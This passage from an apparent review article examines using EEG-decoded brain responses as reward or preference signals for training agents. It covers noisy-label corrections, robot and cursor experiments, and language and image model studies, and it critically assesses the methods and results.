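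Their second method needs only one of the two error rates, the chance $e_+$ of rejecting a good answer. Instead of using a reward, it multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $e_+$ and the update for a rejected one by $e_+ - 1$. With $e_+ = 0.34$, these weights are 0.34 and −0.66. The average weight is 0.66 × 0.34 − 0.34 × 0.66 = 0 for a good answer and negative for a bad one, so on average training only makes bad answers less likely. The weights never exceed 1 in size, which avoids the inflated noise of the surrogate reward. Both methods improved mathematical reasoning in experiments by Cai and colleagues, and this one was more stable under heavy noise.

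All this depends on knowing the error rates. Calibration provides an estimate, but its staged mistakes may be easier to decode than those the system makes later. Wang, Liu and Li estimate the rates by collecting repeated rewards for the same situation and action, which would be difficult with viewers who get used to what they see. Cai and colleagues use another language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. A neural feedback project could do something similar by asking the viewer to rate a few randomly chosen outputs explicitly, though this would bring back some of the clicking it was meant to avoid.

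Most tests also include only random errors. Santaniello and colleagues flipped some of their decoder's labels at random and found that the gains from changing Q-values shrank, bringing performance closer to that of training without brain data. This supports their view that the gains came from the neural signal, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform with a decoder that consistently misreads one kind of movement. Cai and colleagues did test noise that broke their assumptions and report that both corrections still worked. However, when error rates vary with the answer, their formulas correct only for the average rates and leave some bias.

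### Correcting noisy preference pairs

Preference pairs allow similar corrections. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a label is the wrong way round, and write $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ for the DPO loss when $a$ counts as the preferred answer. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)$$

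This stops the policy from becoming too sure of any one label. The decoder that ranks 72% of its decisive pairs correctly mislabels the other 28%, so the loss on its labels is lowest when the policy gives the recorded winner a 72% chance of being better.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that the conservative loss is still biased, and propose subtracting the opposite loss instead:

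$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given. Their bound on the remaining error grows with $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable values in the policy and $n$ is the number of pairs. At $\varepsilon = 0.28$, reaching the same bound takes about five times as many pairs as with perfect labels. The proof assumes a simplified kind of policy and a known flip rate that is below one half and the same for every pair. In practice, the researchers try several rates and choose the one that works best on held-out data.

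A single flip rate poorly describes a decoder whose accuracy varies widely from one comparison to the next. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the probability of a flip depend on the prompt and answers. This fits neural scores better, but a developer then has to learn when the decoder fails as well as what people prefer.

Newer methods adjust the updates during training. *CompassDPO* (2026) reduces the parts of an update that conflict with what the paper calls the current margin signal, and limits the influence of a few extreme examples. In tests with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset randomly flipped, CompassDPO performed best throughout. The conservative and robust losses slowed the decline in performance but still did noticeably worse at the higher rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) keeps a pair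 at full weight if the model ranks it the same way as the label, and reduces the weight if the model ranks it the opposite way. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the resulting model's win rate did not fall as the noise increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

These flip rates cover a decoder with 72% pair accuracy, but only for pairs with a real winner. Luo and colleagues' method also assumes that the model is already roughly right, since its theoretical guarantee requires an initial fit that points in the correct direction. That assumption is reasonable for removing random flips. With neural feedback, however, a label that contradicts the model could equally be a genuine reaction that the model failed to predict, and the method would still reduce the label's weight.

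## Experiments with cursors, games and robots

The corrections in the previous section assume that a score depends, however noisily, on what the agent did. In a live experiment it does, because a person watches the agent learn and each reading is a reaction to its latest action. In a replay, researchers feed old recordings to the decoder while a new agent trains, so the people in the recordings were reacting to something else. In a simulation, a program provides the feedback instead of a person. It flags the agent's wrong actions but deliberately makes mistakes at a chosen rate, such as the error rate of a real decoder.

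### Implicit cursor control

Thorsten Zander tested the idea with a cursor years before his company proposed it for chatbots. *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 19 people saw a four-by-four grid of points with a red target in one corner. About every three seconds, a cursor jumped to a neighbouring point in one of up to eight directions. A press release from idw, a German science news service, compares the task to the party game in which players call out "hot" or "cold". Participants pressed one of two keys to report whether they judged each jump acceptable for reaching the target. The computer logged the key presses but did not use them to move the cursor.

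The cursor moved at random for the first 600 jumps, which took about half an hour. The researchers then fitted a linear decoder for each person, using only the recordings of jumps straight towards the target and jumps at least 135 degrees off course. Sixteen of the participants then watched two more blocks of 120 jumps in a live loop, one on the same grid and one on a six-by-six grid.

In the live blocks, the program gave each direction a probability. It raised that probability when the decoder classified a jump in that direction as correct and lowered it when the decoder classified the jump as incorrect. For example, suppose all eight directions start at 12.5% and one favourable reading doubles a direction's weight. Its probability rises to 2/9, or about 22%, and each of the others falls to about 11%. Because the probabilities applied to directions rather than locations, a reaction to a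 jump in one part of the grid also helped elsewhere.

The cursor took a median of 27 jumps to reach the target when it moved at random and 13 when it used neural feedback. With a simulated decoder that was always right, the median was 10. This was more than the shortest route of two jumps because the cursor still chose its direction by chance from the changing probabilities. Neural feedback also helped on the larger grid, even though the decoder had no training data from that grid. The medians there were 90 jumps for random movement, 23 with neural feedback and 14 with the simulated decoder.

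On the small grid, seven participants each had one attempt that reached the limit of 55 jumps without a hit, which the medians do not show. The 16 participants watched 1,920 live jumps on that grid, and the cursor hit the target 88 times, or about once every 22 jumps. Random movement also produces long attempts, so the comparison still clearly favours neural feedback.

The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor, though they consciously judged every jump and pressed a key to report the result. Zander says in the press release that the interface detected "unconscious brain signals", but only the participants' influence on the cursor was outside their awareness. The experiment shows that people can steer a machine without intending to, but not that the method works when they aren't evaluating anything.

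The program reduced each decoder output to "correct" or "incorrect", but the brain response contained more information than that. An early peak in the response, about 180 milliseconds after the jump, and the decoder's output both changed steadily with the angle between the jump and the target. The decoder had learned only from the two extremes, so its output evidently reflected the size of an error to some extent. The relationship weakened at the largest angles, where the brain responses to the top three groups did not differ significantly. Zander and colleagues suggest that later systems could use the finer grades.

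### Teaching a robot arm

Engineers first considered using error responses to recover from a machine's mistakes, for instance when a brain-controlled wheelchair or speller misread a command. In *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez (2010) proposed that a robot could learn from these responses instead. The decoded response would serve as the reward, so nobody would have to enter one after every attempt. They reported that they could distinguish different levels of error in single trials and use the decoded rewards to learn new tasks similar to the original one.

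Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez also tested whether a physical robot produces the same response as their simulated one. In *Single Trial Recognition of Error-Related Potentials During Observation of Robot Operation*, four men each watched a real arm make 500 reaches, each to one of five positions. The middle position was correct, its neighbours were small errors and the outer two were large errors. The decoder distinguished correct reaches from errors with about 80% accuracy, but small errors from large ones with only 58% to 60%. The study did not train a robot on these signals. Its results suggest that a robot could learn from them that it had made a mistake, but little about how bad the mistake was.

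Live training of a real robot arm followed in 2015, when Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues tested 12 people on three tasks in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*. In the first task, a cursor moved left or right along a row of nine positions. In the others, a simulated arm and then a real one moved up, down, left or right among 13 positions. The participants knew which position was the target, but the machine did not. For calibration, they watched about 350 moves, 20% of them wrong, which took 25 minutes on average and at most 45.

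The machine then started from scratch for each target and made 100 moves while the participant watched. Its reward $r$ was −1 if the decoder detected an error response and +1 otherwise. It used Q-learning, which updates the value of a move $a$ from position $s$ as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + 0.1\,\big[r + 0.4\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the new position. All values start at zero, so one favourable reading raises a move's value to 0.1. If the decoder then wrongly reports an error for the same move, and the values at the next position are still zero, the value falls to −0.01. A single misreading can cancel a correct reading, so the machine has to try moves repeatedly. It moved at random at first, then gradually relied more on the moves with the highest values, but kept making random moves at least 20% of the time.

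The decoder's average accuracy was 74% for the cursor, 73% for the simulated arm and 74% for the real one. With neural feedback, the machines reached an average of 12.4, 12.5 and 12.8 targets in 100 moves, against about 2.3 for random movement. If every permitted starting point was equally likely, a cursor that always took the shortest route would have reached about 20. The real arm did about as well, at 12.5, on two targets the researchers left out of calibration.

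By the end of a run, the cursor needed about 1.2 times as many moves as the shortest route, while the arms needed about 2 times as many as the shortest route on the targets used in calibration. Iturrate and colleagues attribute the arms' slower learning to their larger number of positions and moves. The number of readings per choice supports this explanation. The cursor had nine positions with two moves each, or at most 18 choices, so 100 readings cover each choice five or six times. The arms had thirteen positions with four moves each, or up to 52 choices, so the same number of readings covers each choice about twice.

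The researchers also checked whether the decoder was responding to eye movements, since people's eyes follow a moving arm. They used the same decoder to tell the directions of movement apart, testing correct moves and errors separately, and it scored between 49% and 52%, no better than chance. The decoder's accuracy at detecting errors also stayed about the same throughout each run, even though errors were far more common at the start, when the machine moved at random, than during calibration. This is some evidence that the decoder did more than detect rare events.

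### Using a list of possible goals

This method soon needs too many readings as tasks get larger. Iturrate Gil's doctoral thesis, *Robot learning and control using error-related cognitive brain signals* (2014), explains that the learning time grows exponentially with the size of the task. His solution is to give the robot more information in advance. If the target must be one of a few known positions, the robot can calculate the best route to each and use the brain responses only to identify which target the person has in mind. This cut the learning time from tens of minutes to as little as half a minute.

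Suppose the target is one of two cups, and the arm moves towards the left cup and away from the right one. If the decoder is 74% accurate, a reading of "correct" multiplies the odds that the target is the left cup by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Four such readings multiply the odds by about 66. Each reading helps to choose between two complete plans, whereas in ordinary Q-learning it mainly changes the value of one move from one position.

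*Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals* (Iturrate et al., 2013) used error responses to infer a person's goal. The robot found and reached its target in a grid world, and the paper describes the results with a real mobile robot as promising but preliminary.

The thesis also uses the list of goals to avoid calibration. For each possible target, the computer assumes the person wants it, labels every move as right or wrong, and trains a decoder on those labels. It then chooses the decoder that best fits the recorded signals. A wrong target makes many of the labels wrong, which should make the brain responses harder to separate. This method works only if designers can list the possible goals and the actions that serve each one. They can do that for 13 positions on a panel, but not for everything a person might want from a chatbot.

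### Gestures, obstacles and games

The robot in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* had to learn what a person's gestures meant. A participant made a gesture, the robot chose an action, and a decoder checked the participant's EEG for an error response. Seven people did this live with a simulated robot, and the study then tested a real one. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91% with the simulated robot and 90% with the real one, and in both cases the robot learned which action belonged to which gesture. It used a contextual bandit, which treats each choice as a separate problem with an immediate reward, so it never had to work out which of several earlier actions had caused a mistake.

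Akinola and colleagues applied live feedback to navigation in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2020). A person watched a robot's early attempts to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the researchers used the decoded brain responses to train a rough policy, which then guided the robot's exploration as it learned from an ordinary reward. With only the ordinary reward, the robot struggled to avoid the obstacles or failed to advance towards the goal, whereas the guided robot learned to avoid them with a high success rate. Training required the person only in the early stages, so a fairly noisy signal could still be useful.

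Xu and colleagues, whose reward model appears in the previous section, had people watch three simple navigation games live. They found that a decoder calibrated on one game could detect error responses in another. In their more efficient method, viewers reacted to real moves in the game the agent was learning, unlike people who watched a replay in another experiment, but they never saw what the agent later learned to do.

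Mistakes in most of these tasks are objective, since a move either brings the cursor closer to the target or doesn't. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, a 2021 paper by Batzianoulis and colleagues, describes a task closer to personal preference. People controlled a robot arm with a joystick while software helped it avoid obstacles, and the system used their error responses to adjust how closely the arm passed the obstacles. According to a summary on downes.ca, the system could learn a user's preference from fewer than five demonstrations. It decoded signals from the eyes as well as the brain, so its success doesn't show how much the brain signals contributed.

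### Replayed recordings and a simulated arm

Robotics papers from 2025 use harder tasks but no live viewers. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past other objects to a goal. The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot make unexpected moves. For each person, they trained a neural network decoder on the other 11 people's recordings. Most decoders were 70% to 90% accurate, but a few were barely better than chance.

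The arm learned with the soft actor-critic algorithm, which suits continuous movements and can reuse past experience. Each participant's decoder supplied feedback for five training runs of 150,000 steps. One baseline used a sparse reward, based only on success and collisions. Another used a dense reward, which also gave the arm credit for staying close to a route the researchers had chosen in advance.

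In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with neural feedback, 0% with the sparse reward and 54% with the dense reward. The researchers call the neural and dense results comparable, although they differ by 15 percentage points. They attribute the arm's less direct routes to human preferences for keeping clear of obstacles, but they measured its paths against the predefined route, and the 12 participants never expressed a preference about this arm's movements.

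The seven-jointed arm from the previous section comes from a follow-up by the same group, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. The researchers used the same dataset in a similar task and trained for 250,000 steps. Success was highest with a weight of 0.3, but the full results do not form a smooth pattern:

| Weight of the neural reward | Success rate | Collisions per attempt |
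|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

The researchers conclude that small to moderate weights consistently reduced collisions, but in their results, collisions were more frequent at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than with no neural reward. The success rates had standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points. If the average success rates with no neural reward and with a weight of 0.3 each come from five runs, the 15-point difference between them has a standard error of about 26 points. If each comes from 60 runs, five per participant, the standard error is about 8 points. The improvement may be real, but it is much less certain than it looks from the learning curves.

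The two papers' results also differ on the best weight. Kim and colleagues got their highest returns with a weight of 0.7 in the first study, but in the second a weight of 0.5 did worse than no neural feedback. Their formulas for the neural reward differ only by a constant, which is harmless if every attempt lasts the same number of steps. The conflicting results could be due to the longer training, other changes to the task, or chance.

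A more basic problem is that the people in the dataset never saw the arm, so their recordings had no clear connection to it. In the first paper, the researchers describe the recordings as "time-aligned", and in the second they say they streamed them in sequence. Neither paper explains how a recording of someone noticing a mistake would coincide with a mistake by the simulated arm.

If a program selected an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the simulator already had a way to identify wrong actions, and the EEG added realistic decoding errors but no human judgement of the arm. If the recordings ran in their original order, the neural reward was unrelated to the arm's actions, and any improvement had another cause, such as chance or more varied exploration. Researchers could test this by shuffling the recordings. If shuffling made no difference, the arm was not learning from the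 human reactions. Neither paper reports such a control.

The results for individual participants do not settle whether the EEG affected learning. In the second study, neural feedback with a weight of 0.3 sped up learning for nearly all 12 participants, including some whose decoders were only moderately accurate. The researchers present this as evidence of robustness, but a weak link between decoder accuracy and learning would also be expected if the recordings carried no information about the arm. The first paper reports that more accurate decoders generally went with better learning, which suggests that the EEG had some effect, but it gives no statistic for this relationship.

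The group needed recordings because training took so many steps. The first study used two-second windows of EEG, so collecting a separate window for each of 150,000 steps would take about 83 hours of watching. In the live experiments by Iturrate and colleagues, learning to reach one target with an arm took 100 readings, or between five and six minutes. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Suzie Kim's master's thesis, reports the same experiment as the first paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

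Replays can still be useful because they contain real noise and real differences between people. They can show how a learning rule copes with an imperfect decoder, provided the researchers explain how they match recordings to actions. The experiment by Santaniello and colleagues with recorded fNIRS has the same general limitation. In a simulation, researchers can vary the error rate alone, but the errors follow whatever pattern they programmed. KAIST's correction tests for Neural Value Alignment also relied on simulation. Only live experiments can show how people respond as an agent improves, their expectations change and they grow tired.

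*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) rewards a driving agent using a learned model that predicts people's brain responses. Unlike replayed responses, predicted ones can change with the agent's behaviour, but researchers would still have to check them against live viewers' responses in unfamiliar situations.

### Comparison with button presses

The table puts the main results together. The last column shows what happened, or would have happened, with better information than the decoder provided.

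| Study and task | Feedback | Without neural feedback | With neural feedback | With better information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zander and colleagues, small grid | Live | 27 jumps to the target | 13 | 10 (simulated perfect decoder) |
| Zander and colleagues, large grid | Live | 90 jumps to the target | 23 | 14 (simulated perfect decoder) |
| Iturrate and colleagues, cursor | Live | 2.3 targets in 100 moves | 12.4 | About 20 (always the shortest route) |
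| Iturrate and colleagues, real arm | Live | 2.3 targets in 100 moves | 12.8 | Not tested |
| Kim and colleagues, simulated arm | Replay | 0% success | 39% | 54% (dense reward) |
| *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, weight 0.3 | Replay | 22% success | 37% | Not tested |

No study in this series seems to have trained one agent on people's brain responses and another on the same people's button presses. Most of the baselines are random movement or a sparse reward, so they show that neural feedback is better than very little feedback, but not that it is better than asking the viewer.

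Zander and colleagues came closest to comparing EEG with key presses, since their participants pressed a key after every jump, but they did not run the same program on those key presses. The simulated perfect decoder gives a rough estimate of how key presses would have performed, because it counted any jump within 45 degrees of the target as correct, much as a careful person would. By that estimate, the cursor took about three more jumps with EEG than it would have with key presses on the small grid, and about nine more on the large one.

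By the formula in the previous section, a decoder with 74% accuracy provides about 0.17 bits per reading when right and wrong moves are equally common. If people press the correct key 98% of the time, each press provides about 0.86 bits, about five times as much. A viewer with two or more seconds between moves has plenty of time to press a key.

Neural feedback could still be worthwhile if it took less effort than pressing a button, but these experiments provide little evidence that it does. Iturrate and colleagues had nine people who were not in the main experiment rate the workload of the three tasks on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The averages were 28 for the cursor, 42 for the simulated arm and 47 for the real one. Nobody rated a version with buttons, so it is unclear whether pressing one would have added much to the workload. Participants in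 the main experiment also had to save their blinks and eye movements for rest periods, which someone pressing a button would not have to do.

The live results are convincing for short tasks with obvious errors. A person who knows the goal and sees one move at a time can teach a machine through brain responses alone, even when the decoder is wrong about a quarter of the time. The method is easiest to justify for people who cannot press a button or speak, although all 12 volunteers who taught the robot arm were able-bodied. Other people could indicate the target faster by pressing a button or speaking, since the method takes about 25 minutes of calibration and several minutes of watching to teach the arm which of 13 positions to reach.

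## Experiments with language and image models

The brain's reaction to a mistake in a sentence depends on the sentence's meaning and on what the reader knows, believes and expects, whereas anyone watching can see a cursor jump away from its target. Few researchers have tried to use reactions to language for AI training. The four main studies, all from 2025 and 2026, each cover part of the process. One decodes reactions to sentences, another trains a language model on decoded scores, a third adds EEG to reward models and a fourth uses EEG to control an image generator. None of them trains a language model on people's brain responses to its own text.

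### False statements and moral disagreement

In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025), thirteen people read true and false statements one word at a time. For a moral task, the same people watched 16 news clips, each about a minute long, on immigration, racism, gender equality or LGBTQ rights. After each clip they read ten statements that they believed were YouTube comments from strangers, though the researchers had written them. After a clip about the oppression of women in Iran, for example, one statement called for more independence for these women and another for imprisoning those who do not cover their heads. Only the last word revealed which view a statement took, just as only the last word in the factual task revealed whether a statement was true.

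The researchers fitted separate decoders for three distinctions. The calibration figures come from cross-validation on 80% of each person's trials, and the test figures from the remaining 20%.

| Distinction | Calibration | Test | Test with brain sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral word | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agreement or disagreement with a moral statement | 49% | 52% | 52% |
| True or false statement | 66% | 62% | 59% |

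The paper's abstract gives the calibration accuracies of 78% and 66%, but the test accuracies better indicate how a decoder would perform in use. The test accuracy of 62% for false statements is still clearly better than guessing for the group as a whole, because the standard deviation between people was 10 percentage points, which gives the average a standard error of about 3. However, a reading at 62% accuracy provides only about 0.04 bits of information, roughly half as much as one at 66%, and a majority vote would need about 45 independent readings instead of 25 to be right 95% of the time.

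Even the test figure is somewhat inflated. Participants pressed a button after every statement here too, and the researchers used the answers to remove misjudged and uncertain statements from both the training and test data. A live system could not do this without asking the reader. Gherman and Zander acknowledge the problem and recommend experiments without explicit feedback, since people may process a statement differently when they know they have to judge it.

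The decoder could also have relied on people's preparation to press one key or the other. But participants used the same two keys to agree or disagree in the moral task, and the decoder could not tell the two responses apart. Preparation for the key press is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result for false statements.

The 76% for moral words is much harder to interpret. The neutral words, such as "should", "generally" and "idea", came from the middle of sentences and directly followed another word. The moral words always came last, after a cross shown for about half a second. They also completed the meaning of the sentence, so participants then knew which key to press. A decoder could have reached 76% by detecting any of these differences without responding to morality. Gherman and Zander mention the difference in position, and add that moral words are usually more emotional and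 more meaningful than the neutral ones they chose. Comparing the last words of moral statements with the last words of factual statements would remove most of these differences, and the team already has recordings of both.

Gherman and Zander consider the comparison between agreement and disagreement a more direct test of moral judgement, but during calibration the decoder beat chance on it for only one of the 13 participants, or two when it used only brain sources. The conditions should have favoured the decoder. The researchers had used four questionnaires to find people with egalitarian views on race, gender and sexuality, so they could be fairly sure which statements would provoke disagreement. They also showed the news clips to make reactions stronger.

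Because the participants were chosen for their similar views, even a successful result would have been ambiguous. Nearly every statement they rejected was also hostile to some group, so a decoder might have learned to detect hostile language instead of disagreement. Van Berkum and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting people with opposed views, and found a difference in the averaged EEG. But Gherman and Zander cite a 2023 dissertation in which Andreessen applied single-trial decoders to those recordings and also got results no better than chance. Evidently, an opinion can produce an EEG difference that is detectable in the average of many trials but too weak to detect in a single trial.

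The researchers expected false statements to produce an N400. They found no N400, but a broad positive wave after about 500 milliseconds, which they interpret as a P600. They suggest this is because none of the participants was a native English speaker. If so, a decoder fitted to these students might work less well for people reading in their first language.

Both authors worked for Zander Labs and declare this as a conflict of interest. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the study through Zander's professorship. The authors reported the failed comparison prominently despite their commercial interest, but replication by a group without a stake in the method would be valuable.

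The natural next step is to apply these decoders to the recordings from the simulated chatbot. Gherman and Zander left this for a later study, which they do not seem to have published yet. Zander's group has since moved on to speech. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Wicke and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that applies existing decoders for mental workload and agreement to conversations with an AI system. Participants do a spelling task and a sentence-completion task, and software transcribes the conversation and matches each word to the continuous decoder output.

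Brain responses are easier to match to individual words in speech than in text, because a recording shows when each word reaches the listener, whereas readers choose their own pace. The pilot tests whether decoders work outside the tasks they were developed on and does not train a language model. It is not an independent replication, since several of the researchers, including Zander, list an affiliation with the company Auryal.

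### Training a language model on old recordings

Harada and Oseki fine-tuned a language model on scores that came partly from EEG. They used existing recordings from the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus (ZuCo), a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking data from people reading sentences. In the part they used, 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews and tried to judge whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The eye tracker showed when a reader was looking at each word, which gave the researchers 840 EEG features per word.

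The sentences already had sentiment labels from another dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which rated 140 as positive, 137 as neutral and 123 as negative. Harada and Oseki turned these labels into preferences by treating every positive sentence as better than every neutral or negative one. "Preferred" therefore meant "positive about the film", not that a reader liked the sentence, agreed with it or found it well written. The readers were also deliberately classifying sentiment rather than reading passively.

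The decoder was Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The researchers divided the sentences into ten groups, called folds, and tested each decoder on a fold left out of its training. The table shows how often the decoder ranked a pair correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The second version of Llama had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
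|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

With the first model, text alone raises accuracy 29.3 percentage points above guessing and EEG adds another 3.6, so about nine-tenths of the improvement comes from the text. EEG has a larger advantage over noise, at 7.5 points, but about half of that gap exists because adding noise made the decoder less accurate than text alone. Random numbers give a large network more opportunities to learn accidental patterns from a few hundred sentences. Text alone is therefore the fairer baseline.

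The gain from EEG may also rest on very few sentences. Each fold contained 14 positive and 26 other sentences, giving 364 pairs per fold and 3,640 in all. A gain of 3.6 points corresponds to about 131 of these pairs. Each positive sentence appears in 26 pairs, so moving five positive sentences from the bottom of their fold's ranking to the top would produce a gain of about this size. The researchers report the gain as statistically significant, but a proper test has to account for each sentence appearing in many pairs.

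A more basic problem comes from the labels. Information theory describes what EEG adds to text as

$$I(J;E \mid T) = H(J \mid T) - H(J \mid T,E)$$

Here $J$ is the judgement, $T$ is the text and $E$ is the EEG recording. $H(J \mid T)$ is the uncertainty about the judgement that remains once the text is known, and $H(J \mid T,E)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the recording is also known. Each sentence in this dataset has one fixed label for all readers, so a perfect text model could rank every pair correctly. $H(J \mid T)$ is therefore zero, and the EEG cannot reduce it further.

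The gain that Harada and Oseki measured can only mean that EEG made up for weaknesses in their text model, which had learned the task from about 360 sentences. That could still be useful, but a better text model would achieve the same gain without EEG. The labels would have to be the readers' own opinions for EEG to add information that no text model could supply, because two people could then judge the same sentence differently.

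The next stage used the decoder's rankings and DPO to fine-tune GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, to write more positive film reviews. Harada and Oseki compared three kinds of feedback: rankings from text and EEG, rankings from text alone (which they call AI feedback), and human ratings on a five-point scale. GPT-4o then judged which model's reviews were more positive. The model trained with EEG beat the original GPT-2-large and did about as well as the models trained on the other two kinds of feedback, or slightly better.

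This result does not show that brain signals can replace ratings. The researchers had human ratings for only 47 sentences, from which they made 506 pairs, and they used only these pairs for all three kinds of feedback. If the decoders were as accurate on these pairs as on the full set, the EEG version gave only about 18 more correct labels than the text-only version. Three models that learned from the same texts with mostly the same labels should write similar reviews. The most informative result is that feedback without any EEG worked about as well.

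The description of the 506 pairs is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Harada and Oseki report 22 positive, 6 neutral and 17 negative rated sentences, which add up to 45, not 47. Pairing each positive sentence with each of the other 23 gives exactly 506 pairs. The researchers say they took the same pairs from the EEG-scored set, but that set only contains pairs from within a fold. With 14 positive sentences per fold, it could include at most 322 of the 506. The other pairs would have to combine scores from separately trained decoders, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not put on a common scale.

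One prompt for the model trained with EEG was the opening of a negative review, a question about whether anyone needs a 77-minute film to explain something obvious. The model replied "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film. This counts as a success when the goal is positive sentiment, but someone reading the review would probably find the change of opinion absurd. Neither GPT-4o's judgement nor the study's other measure, a sentiment classifier, would penalise that change. Both measures also rely on text alone, and a model that can recognise positive reviews well enough to grade the experiment could have labelled the training pairs too.

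### When a decoder ignores the brain

Other research on ZuCo shows how easily a language model can make an uninformative brain signal look informative. Several groups have used the corpus to build systems meant to use a person's EEG to reconstruct the sentence they are reading. Many tested these systems with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words before it predicts each new one. After "the film was a complete waste of", a language model will predict "time" whatever the EEG contains.

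In *EEG-to-Text Translation* (2025), the best system scored 44.4% with teacher forcing and 18.2% without it on a measure of how many generated words also appear in the real sentence. On a stricter measure that also counts pairs of neighbouring words, the score fell from 26.6% to 4.4%. The lower scores do not prove that the system was reading anything from the brain, because it could score points by generating common words such as "the" and "film", which appear in almost any review.

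*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) proposed checking whether a model uses its EEG input by training one model on EEG and another on random noise, then testing each on both. If the model trained on EEG does just as well on noise, it is ignoring the recording. If the model trained on noise does equally well when tested on noise, it has learned the task without any brain data. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), independent analyses found that some systems perform similarly on EEG and noise under teacher forcing. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that three earlier systems show "full signal neglect" once teacher forcing is removed, meaning their output does not depend on the EEG.

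This criticism is about decoders that generate text, whereas Harada and Oseki's scores text it is given. Their decoder also did worse with noise than with EEG, so it didn't fail in the same way. But like those decoders, it gives a powerful language model a weak brain signal alongside highly informative text. Testing the EEG-trained decoder on noise would show how much it relies on the recording.

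### Judging answers about pictures

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) addresses one weakness of using ZuCo, because its recordings come from people judging AI output. The dataset concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers recorded EEG from 21 participants as they compared pairs of answers from VLFeedback, an existing collection. They have made the dataset public and describe it as the first to combine EEG with preference judgements of this kind.

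Real EEG consistently predicted preferences better than noise did. The link was clearer for human preference labels than for labels from an AI system, as one would expect if the recordings reflected people's own judgements. But combining the EEG with pretrained reward models did not beat using the reward models alone.

These results can both be true. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 75% chance of being better, which is odds of 3 to 1, and an EEG decoder with 55% accuracy picks answer B. If their errors are independent, the EEG reading divides the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, leaving them at roughly 2.5 to 1 in favour of A. The EEG adds information, but it can change the choice only when the reward model's probability is close to 50%. Counting correct choices could therefore miss a small contribution from the EEG. A measure that also accounts for the confidence of each prediction,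 such as the Bradley–Terry loss, would be more sensitive. Alternatively, the EEG may mostly repeat information the reward model already has.

The participants were also deliberately comparing two answers, which required them to keep both in mind, weigh them and reach a decision. The EEG may reflect any of these steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a person who simply reads one answer produces a usable signal. Participants could also report their choice with a click, so decoding it from EEG would be useful only if the recording added something, such as how confident they were.

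### An image generator with a brain-controlled stop button

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* comes closest to a working system. Ten healthy volunteers, with an average age of 21.5, each judged 130 generated images. They read a prompt for five seconds, saw the image beside it for three seconds and then pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They rated each image again immediately afterwards, and the researchers discarded trials where the two ratings differed. This removed the images people were unsure about, so decoding was easier than it would be in ordinary use.

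The decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press. LaBraM, an EEG foundation model, was the best of seven models and classified 80.7% of trials correctly. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, reached 77.9%, and EEGNet reached 70.2%. The researchers selected at most 50 trials of each kind per person, so guessing would give 50%.

This is far better than the 62% for false statements, but the tasks are very different. An image with the wrong number of objects is visibly wrong, and the participants knew they would have to rate it. The researchers argue that the decoder was not simply detecting preparation for the button press. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and it fell least when they removed the electrodes over the brain's movement areas. That is reasonable evidence, though people can begin preparing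 a movement more than a second in advance.

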